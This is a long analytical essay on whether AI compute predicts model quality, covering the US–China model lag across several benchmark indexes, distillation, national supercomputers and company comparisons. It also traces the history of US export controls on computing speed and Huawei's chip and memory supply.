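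Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute gap several-fold without closing it. If it cut a 10-fold gap to between 2-fold and 3.3-fold, the lag at g = 10 would fall from 12 months to between four and six. Distillation may be the follower's best option, but distilled models may do worse outside the tests their developers aimed at, and the leader can keep its strongest models private. The follower probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

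Finally, a government could pool its country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a 2025 forecast, assumed that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15. If China put two thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have 10 per cent of world compute, against 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. The relevant ratio would then fall from 5 to between 1.5 and 2, and the lag at g = 10 would be two to four months. The forecast itself has China three to six months behind through 2028. But other companies couldn't use the pooled chips to serve customers or try different ideas.

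American compute is also becoming more concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. Anthropic's use of SpaceX's first Colossus cluster shows that chips can move to a stronger developer without a government order.

### How a leader can pull away

A leader with more chips can test more ideas at a realistic scale. Since most R&D compute goes into experiments, a tenfold advantage may matter more for experiments than for any single training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, even though they could learn from the leaders. MiniMax's share for final runs, 22.6 per cent, was higher than OpenAI's, as expected of a company that copies more. Z.ai's was only 12.3 per cent, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too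 few for a firm conclusion.

Talent probably doesn't cancel this advantage. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. China could still end up with more good researchers, since it produces twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States, but those researchers would need chips to test their ideas.

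AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap further, because a leader can use its new models before anyone else and has more chips to run them on. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The Rundown AI reports that in August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since at least January 2025. OpenAI's compute also grew, so the agents may not be the only cause of the increase.

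How far this goes depends on whether people or chips limit research. The AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in research staff, with every researcher as good as the best humans, and found that progress sped up only 25-fold because experiments still needed compute. If that is roughly right, a follower that had equally good AI researchers would still be held back by its chips. If both sides sped up equally, the formula would give a shorter lag in months, but each month would contain much more progress.

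### Users and agents

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the quality of a country's best model is a poor measure of America's compute advantage. Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them everywhere. China can set aside enough chips for a few competitive models, but it can support fewer leading companies, try fewer approaches and serve fewer users than the United States. If AI systems become "virtual employees", a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many.

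The lag formula supports this argument. If a leader goes from 10 to 20 times a rival's compute, its lead grows by less than four months at g = 10, but the rival can run only half as many agents for each one the leader runs. Compute counts should therefore predict the scale of AI use better than they predict which country has the best model.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies have already reached this limit. According to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions when it neared its server capacity. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* argues that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry. That fits Epoch AI's figures, which put OpenAI only slightly below China. According to Epoch AI's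 *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than supply capacity, so extra chips would probably be used.

A country with fewer chips may be able to get more use out of each one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese developers as focused on efficiency, wide adoption and AI in physical products, partly because large-scale compute is scarce. A company that handles routine tasks with a model requiring a tenth of the computation needs a tenth of the chips. American companies can use small models too, so this narrows the gap only if Chinese companies are better at building them or more willing to use them. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, China has a sizable advantage in robots, self-driving vehicles and other physical uses of AI. Like the AI inside weapons, these can run largely on small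 chips that national counts leave out.

A stronger reply is that China's influence abroad can grow faster than its own stock of chips, because its companies release open-weight models and users supply the chips to run them. A German manufacturer, for example, can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in Frankfurt. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, contrasts this open-weight strategy with the American bet on frontier models. However, Chinese companies earn less this way than by selling access themselves, which leaves them less money for the next model.

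Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they didn't, at least on Epoch AI's index. At the end of that year, the best Chinese model scored 146 and the best American model scored 155.

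## Has the country with more AI compute had the better models?

The United States has had the most AI compute and the best models in every year since 2023, with China second in both. Beyond that, compute has predicted model quality much less well. Chinese models closed part of the gap with American ones in early 2026 while the United States was raising its share of the world's AI chips. Several countries with fast public supercomputers have trained only modest models on them, and the company with the largest data centre doesn't have the best model.

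### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. The figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one rating. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

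As scaling01 explains, the index describes each benchmark with two numbers. The difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and the slope is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Formulas of this kind usually look like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI then gives each model the capability rating that best predicts all its scores. A model doesn't need a score on every test, and full marks on an easy test barely raise its rating. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing other models relative to them.

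The ratings are uncertain enough to matter when estimating a lag of months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is rated 145.1, with an interval of 142.8 to 147.0. The best American models have gained about 14 points a year, so the interval covers more than three months of progress.

The choice of dates can matter even more. Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 on July 25, 2025 with a rating of 145.3, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had announced o3 on December 20, 2024 but released it on April 16, 2025. This version of Qwen3 came 217 days after the announcement and 100 days after the release.

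The table uses release dates and Epoch AI's ratings from spring 2026. For each of three Chinese models that set a new national best, it lists an earlier American model rated at least as high.

| Chinese model | Released | Rating | Earlier American model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 16, 2025) | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 5.7 |
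| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 5.0 |

The lag shrank by a third in under five months. Other analysts had already thought it was short. The security company Recorded Future (2025) put it at three to six months in May 2025.

Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This figure compares types of model rather than countries, but it roughly measures China's lag because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. China also has closed models, which could be better than its open-weight ones.

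Four months may also understate the lag. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by that much. The table's counting rule gives a lag of five to six months for the same part of 2026. All of these figures come from the same index.

### Why a 2.7 per cent gap means very little

The gap sounds much smaller in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led in March with 1,503 points, 2.7 per cent ahead of Dola-Seed-2.0 from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The points come from a leaderboard where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers to the same question they prefer.

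A lead of 2.7 per cent here is about 39 points. The scale works like chess ratings, so the stronger model's expected share of the votes is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would prefer Claude's answer to the Chinese model's about 56 times in 100, a small but real lead.

The percentage gap between the leaderboard ratings has no meaning because the scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would make the gap 8.4 per cent and adding 1,000 would make it 1.6 per cent, even though the votes would be the same.

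The same data also suggest that the gap has not closed. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points, about six points (0.4 per cent) behind OpenAI's o1, which corresponds to a 51 per cent win rate for o1. By this measure, the American lead grew to 39 points over the following year. However, votes also reward an answer's tone and layout, and many everyday questions are too easy to distinguish the best models.

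Newspapers print other percentages that look similar to Stanford's but aren't comparable with it. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Combining these figures with Stanford's would suggest that the gap more than tripled between March and May, then fell by two thirds by October.

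### Tests that developers haven't seen

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, found in its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old.

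CAISI also uses item response theory, but in a simpler form that gives each question a difficulty and no slope. It weights cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, and it committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did very well on older public tests. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 per cent on one school mathematics competition, and scored 90 per cent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap was much wider on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44. On a set of visual puzzles that few outsiders have seen, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and DeepSeek 46.

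Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics tests, so those tests don't show which is better. Developers can also train towards public tests. But test secrecy doesn't explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek did just as badly on a public set of hard security challenges, scoring about 32 per cent against the other model's 71.

On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 rates 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

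The next leading Chinese model did slightly better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, a model six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would put it at most two months behind. On PortBench, though, it scored 42 per cent, no better than DeepSeek had two months earlier.

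CAISI has an obvious interest in the answer. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". But the lags CAISI reports, of eight and six months, are close to those from Epoch AI's ratings. It also publishes results that favour Chinese companies, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

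### One model, several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and scaling01 measured its lag in several ways. The company's own results showed K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, on 30 of 35 benchmarks. Of those 35, 24 tested images or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics. The other estimates are:

| Index | Comparison | Kimi K3's lag (months) |
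|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | smooth trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI | nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | smooth trend lines | 6.1 |

The measured lag is roughly twice as long, or more, on one index as on another. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the weight in Artificial Analysis' index at the time. According to scaling01, this makes it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. K3's rating on Epoch AI's index was preliminary because only a few benchmarks had results.

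All four rows measure the lag backwards, to the date when an American model first reached K3's level. A lag can also be measured forwards, to the date when China will match today's best American model. scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected organisations in April 2026. Extending the Chinese trend line gave March 2027, 11 months later, while the trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a little under nine months. The forward-looking lag is harder to measure but more relevant to how long a lead will last.

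The gap is wider in cybersecurity than on the general indexes. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. In the first, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 on none. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 still finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

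### Is this the lag that compute would predict?

China's measured lag behind the United States is shorter than a simple calculation from compute suggests. If the United States has nine times China's compute, which is near the middle of the published counts, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, China should be about 11 months behind. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of seven months.

The difference would close if effective compute grew about 43-fold a year, which is near the top of the very wide range of estimates, or if China's real disadvantage were about fourfold instead of ninefold. The smaller disadvantage is also plausible, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and train their models on stronger models' answers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi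 K3.

The compute ratio did worse at predicting whether the gap between American and Chinese models would widen or narrow. The American share of the world's AI compute was still rising in the first half of 2026, which suggested a widening gap, but the Chinese lag shrank from 7.5 months to about five. However, companies need months to install chips and more months to train a model, so American chips delivered in early 2026 could hardly have affected models released that April.

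The gap may soon widen. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, states that Z.ai missed its November date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which could slip into early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

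*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that Chinese models will lag by up to nine months. Simple arithmetic makes this believable. By Raschka's rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days on December 3. If no better Chinese model came out before the end of June 2027, the lag would reach almost ten months. If GLM-5.5 were better and came out at the end of March, the lag would peak at about seven months.

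Even a delay of that size wouldn't be a clean test of compute, because Reuters' sources blame both the new limits on renting chips and better safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Moonshot trains mainly on chips rented abroad, while Z.ai has brought part of its own data centre online, using Chinese chips. This difference might help separate the two causes, since Moonshot should slow down more than Z.ai if lost computing power is the main problem.

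### Models from public supercomputers

Below the top two countries, some results don't clearly fit the rule that more compute means better models. Japan, Switzerland and Germany all have public supercomputers near the top of the TOP500, and researchers have used such machines to train language models.

A useful approximation for comparing these models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. So

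training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula uses the smaller number. The result, 3.3 × 10^24, is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24.

| Model | Country | Trained on | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | Amazon's cloud | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
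| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | Japan | Fugaku | 13 billion | 0.38 trillion | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | China | the company's Nvidia H800s | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Switzerland | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Fugaku-LLM was trained with about one seven-hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4 and came out more than a year later. Its developers, from Japanese universities, the research institute RIKEN and several companies, wanted a model that was good at Japanese and whose training data they controlled. Much of their effort went into software, because the Fugaku supercomputer has no GPUs and they had to make its matrix multiplication about six times as fast before training was practical. They used 13,824 of its roughly 159,000 nodes.

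Apertus, a Swiss model, took almost twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek's V3 but scored well below it on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on Alps, the eighth-fastest machine on the June 2025 TOP500.

The two teams had different goals. The Swiss team published its data and training recipe, excluded websites whose owners had objected, and covered more than 1,000 languages. DeepSeek wanted the strongest model it could build with the resources it had. DeepSeek also used a more efficient model design and, soon afterwards, large-scale reinforcement learning.

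Germany's JUPITER supercomputer contains about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s, each about as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. If they all ran at a quarter of their peak speed, they would need a little over four months to do the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI speculatively estimates went into training GPT-5. But JUPITER's owners share it among many scientific projects and are unlikely to give one project the whole machine for that long. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European companies, universities and computing centres that plans to train open models on Europe's public machines, has a budget of about €37 million, while OpenAI spent more than 100 times as much on R&D compute in 2024.

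The United Arab Emirates did surprisingly well before it had much compute at home. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was the largest open-weight language model. The institute trained it on 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, so a ranking by chips located in the Emirates would not have counted them. Two years later another Abu Dhabi team released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Both models depended on foreign companies, and neither led the frontier.

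France had a stronger language-model company than Germany or Switzerland, although both countries had faster public supercomputers. That company, Mistral, is Europe's best-known developer of language models. When it released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, France had no machine in the TOP500's top ten. Epoch AI rates the model at 134.9, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that Google had announced five months earlier, and below DeepSeek-R1, which was then four months old and rates 139.3. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, an Italian public supercomputer, for their help with its first model in 2023.

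A ranking by flagship therefore puts these countries in roughly the wrong order. A ranking by AI chips might do better if it counted the chips each developer rents, but hardly anyone publishes those figures for countries this far down the list.

### DeepSeek and ByteDance

Comparing companies within one country roughly controls for its laws and for much of its access to chips and researchers. In China, the companies with the most chips have often not had the best models.

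DeepSeek's R1, the famous case, came out in January 2025 after about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Four weeks later xAI released a preview of Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.5 × 10^26, almost 90 times as much. The two have nearly the same rating, 139.3 for R1 and 138.7 for Grok 3. The comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek used for experiments, and R1 arrived after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. Even so, the result is very hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger training run produces the better model.

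Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, described in written testimony to a committee of Congress how the start-ups save compute. DeepSeek designed a form of attention (the step in which a model relates each word to the others) that needs less calculation and memory, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed another that can handle texts of up to a million tokens.

ByteDance probably has more AI compute than any other Chinese company. The research firm Omdia estimated that it bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, as many as Tencent and slightly more than Meta, although most were weaker versions made for the Chinese market. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had the best Chinese score on Stanford's preference measure in March 2026, but CAISI's tests have ranked models from a series of start-ups first. CAISI (2025) called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its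 release in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced it in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 moved ahead in June. Z.ai had revenue of just $105 million in 2025.

ByteDance's models may be better than this suggests. CAISI prefers models it can download and run on its own servers, and ByteDance keeps its strongest models on ByteDance servers. The company also needs chips to recommend videos to its users and to run Doubao, its popular chatbot.

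### Meta and xAI

The American companies' model ratings correspond surprisingly well to their compute. The table compares the AI compute each company used at the end of 2025 with its best rating on Epoch AI's index by May 2026.

| Company | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Best model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
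| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark | 155.1 |

The two orders are identical, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the last three ratings are within 1.5 points of each other, and the interval around each is about ten points wide. The match also depends on leaving out Mythos Preview, whose rating scaling01 estimates at 161. Including it would put Anthropic first and lower the rank correlation from 1 to 0.4. By November, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on Artificial Analysis' index even with its publicly available model.

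Meta's million H100-equivalents didn't prevent a bad year, but they probably made its recovery quicker. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers, and Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI laboratory that summer with expensive new staff. A year after Llama 4, Meta's Muse Spark was only about two months behind the first American models to reach its rating. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released 12 days after Muse Spark, was five months behind by the same measure.

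xAI looks like the worst failure of the rule. Its owner, SpaceX, has the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2. Yet on November 10, 2026 Elon Musk said that the company's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported. Grok 4 had been a similar story in July 2025. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for its training is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times GPT-5's, but GPT-5 came out a month later with a rating 2.6 points higher.

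Counting chips towards the company that uses them explains much of the puzzle. Anthropic uses the first Colossus cluster, so some of the capacity that Musk's companies built has supported Claude. SpaceX's own laboratory used the least compute of the five big American developers at the end of 2025. It is less clear how much of Colossus 2 is available for Grok. Musk predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. If it does, Colossus 2 will probably be part of the reason.

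### How strong is the correlation?

With only two countries, a correlation is always +1 or −1, because any two points lie on a straight line. Treating the rest of the world as a third competitor gives three groups that rank in the same order on compute and model quality, which would happen by chance one time in six. Repeating the comparison every year adds little evidence, since whatever put the United States ahead in 2024 was mostly still there in 2025.

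Money is the most obvious shared cause. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global, although Chinese government funds narrow that difference. Investment pays for chips, researchers and data, and lets companies abandon failed models. Talent seems a less convincing explanation for China's seven-month lag behind the US, since China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024.

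Distillation makes the scores harder to interpret. Constantin reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. CAISI's results are better on familiar tests than on new ones, which fits a known weakness of distilled models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak cyber scores. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a distilled model would have fewer such answers to learn from.

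If Chinese models are trained on Claude's answers, part of China's measured ability comes from American chips, because those models benefit indirectly from the compute that trained Claude. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what the country produces itself and what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. We can't tell that from the present lag, and China's compute might predict its independent ability better than it predicts its test scores.

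The evidence supports a fairly strong relationship between compute and model quality at the frontier and a weak one elsewhere. Every company that has led the frontier since 2023 has had access to an enormous amount of compute, so a country without a company that has such access is unlikely to lead. Among developers behind the frontier, a tenfold or even hundredfold difference in training compute has sometimes made almost no difference to model quality. The previous year's lag would have predicted the size of the American lead better than the ratio of chips.

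## What have export controls based on computing speed achieved?

American export controls have kept China short of AI chips, but they haven't stopped it from building the world's fastest supercomputer. In both cases, the US government requires companies to get a licence to sell anything above a set computing speed to buyers in certain countries.

### How the law measures speed

Sellers have to know in advance whether a sale needs a licence, so the law needs a formula that turns a computer's design into a single number. In the 1990s the formula gave a rating in Mtops, the unit in the Stanford study of weapons applications that officials used to set the limits. For a single processor it was roughly

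Mtops = R × (1/3 + W/96)

where R is the processor's speed in millions of operations per second and W is the number of bits in each number. The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and one half for 16-bit numbers. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75 per cent. A computer with 16 processors of 1,000 Mtops each therefore had a rating of 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250 Mtops.

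The table shows the speeds above which American companies needed a licence to sell to countries such as China, Russia and India.

| Announced | Military buyers (Mtops) | Civilian buyers (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

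The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years because ordinary computers kept passing it. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government classed its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. Congress had made the problem worse in 1997 by giving itself 180 days to review any increase, while processor speeds were doubling about every two years. A limit on each machine also did little to stop a buyer from ordering a hundred legal computers and wiring them together.

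In 2006 the government replaced Mtops with adjusted peak performance, which counts only FP64 speed:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × FP64 speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, such as those in Japan's Earth Simulator, and 0.3 for others, presumably because vector processors came closer to their peak speed on scientific programs. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflop/s, which vector machines reached at a peak speed of 0.83 teraflop/s and other machines at 2.5. A single Nvidia H100, even at the lower weight, rates about 20 weighted teraflop/s, or 27 times that limit.

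The rules of October 2022 added a definition of a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a space 80 feet long, 80 feet wide and 6.5 feet high. American companies need a licence to supply processors for such a machine in China. Without the volume limit, the definition could have covered servers scattered across a city. About 1,500 H100s are enough to reach the FP64 threshold.

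Now that Nvidia designs its chips for AI, a buyer needs twice as many of its new Rubin chips as H100s to reach a limit on FP64 computing speed.

### Limits on chips

For individual chips, the government uses a measure that gives credit for low precision, called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. LineShine's LX2 processor has a TPP of about 3,900. The two chips score almost the same on the 2006 measure, at 20 and 18, if both get the lower weight. TPP is a much better guide to their value for AI.

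The 2022 version of the chip rule applied only to chips that had both a TPP of 4,800 and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's speed but slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the office of the Commerce Department that writes these rules, closed the gap. It dropped the test of links and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density matters because a company could otherwise sell the same silicon as several smaller chips, each under the limit. A chip falls under the rule if it meets any of these conditions:

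- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4, far above the limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Its TPP was just too low to meet the second condition, and its density was just too low to meet the third. Yet it could read its memory faster than an H100, which made it useful for answering users. The US government restricted it anyway in April 2025 and relented a few months later.

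Any speed limit encourages this kind of design, but today's limits can stay effective longer than those of the 1990s, because an AI developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, while a weapons designer in the 1990s needed one computer. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, two and a half times the 4,800 limit, so the chip rule is already obsolete by Goodman and colleagues' test of what a foreign buyer can get elsewhere. The limit can still work after China learns to make a restricted chip, as long as it can't make enough of them.

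### Intel's refusal and China's replacements

China's Tianhe-2, once ranked the world's No. 1 supercomputer, used accelerator chips from Intel. Its builder, the National University of Defense Technology, planned to install newer ones to roughly double its peak speed to about 100 petaflop/s. Intel applied for an export licence, and the US government refused. In February 2015 the government also put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, citing suspected work on nuclear weapons.

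Sixteen months later, Sunway TaihuLight took first place with 40,960 Chinese processors and nearly three times Tianhe-2's HPL speed. The ban is unlikely to have prompted China to build it, although many people concluded that the ban had backfired. A team can hardly design a new processor, manufacture tens of thousands of them and build a working supercomputer in 16 months. An earlier Chinese supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, was already running on a processor from the same family in 2011.

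Tianhe-2 is better evidence that the ban produced a substitute. The university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine appeared on the list in June 2018 at 61.4 petaflop/s, up from 33.9. The ban seems to have delayed the upgrade by about three years. It's hard to say whether the United States benefited. A three-year delay could be worthwhile if the aim was to slow weapons research, but the government has published nothing that shows whether the research slowed.

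The Chinese replacements also had weaknesses that HPL doesn't show. TaihuLight's memory was slow, and on HPCG, the test that resembles real simulations, it was more than a third slower than the older Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips.

### Two readings of LineShine

The US government put the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, also known as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, on the Entity List in April 2021. The listing did not stop the centre from building LineShine, which five years later was the top-ranked machine in the world and reportedly has no Western parts.

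The controls probably contributed to LineShine, since a Chinese centre that could buy Nvidia chips would have less reason to pay for a new processor. Some people say the controls caused LineShine by forcing China to build its own chips, but this is harder to support. China was building supercomputers from its own processors well before 2021, and the Matrix-2000 is the only case here in which China clearly replaced a chip after being refused it.

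The opposite reading is that the controls pushed China into building a machine that matters little for AI. LineShine's peak 16-bit speed equals that of only about 11,000 H100s, and it has no GPUs. But the lack of GPUs is weak evidence that the controls shaped the design, because Japan's Fugaku has none either, and Japan was free to buy them. China also has clusters built for AI, such as Sugon 8000.

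LineShine also can't have taken much away from China's AI effort. Its 45,360 processors equal about 3 per cent of the number of AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 for about 240,000 Huawei chips with 96 GB each, or about 23 petabytes. LineShine's 1.5 petabytes equal about 6 per cent of that output, though outsiders haven't established where its memory came from.

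I therefore read LineShine mostly as evidence about scale. A country whose factories can make tens of thousands of good processors can top the TOP500, but competing in AI takes millions, and the controls have hurt China most in producing processors at that scale.

### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be about 880,000 and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would make just under 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia. The figure rises to only 6 per cent at the ends of the confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei.

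Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is more than twice the Institute for Progress's highest estimate, but both are tiny beside American output.

Huawei's main problem in 2026 is the supply of HBM, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Huawei had stockpiled foreign HBM before then, and some has reached it through smugglers since. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

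| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 910Cs make up a larger share of Huawei's compute for the year than of its chips, because each is worth about 0.76 of an H100, against about half for each of the two newer chips. They supply more than a third of the total, and without them Huawei's output would have been about 2.4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

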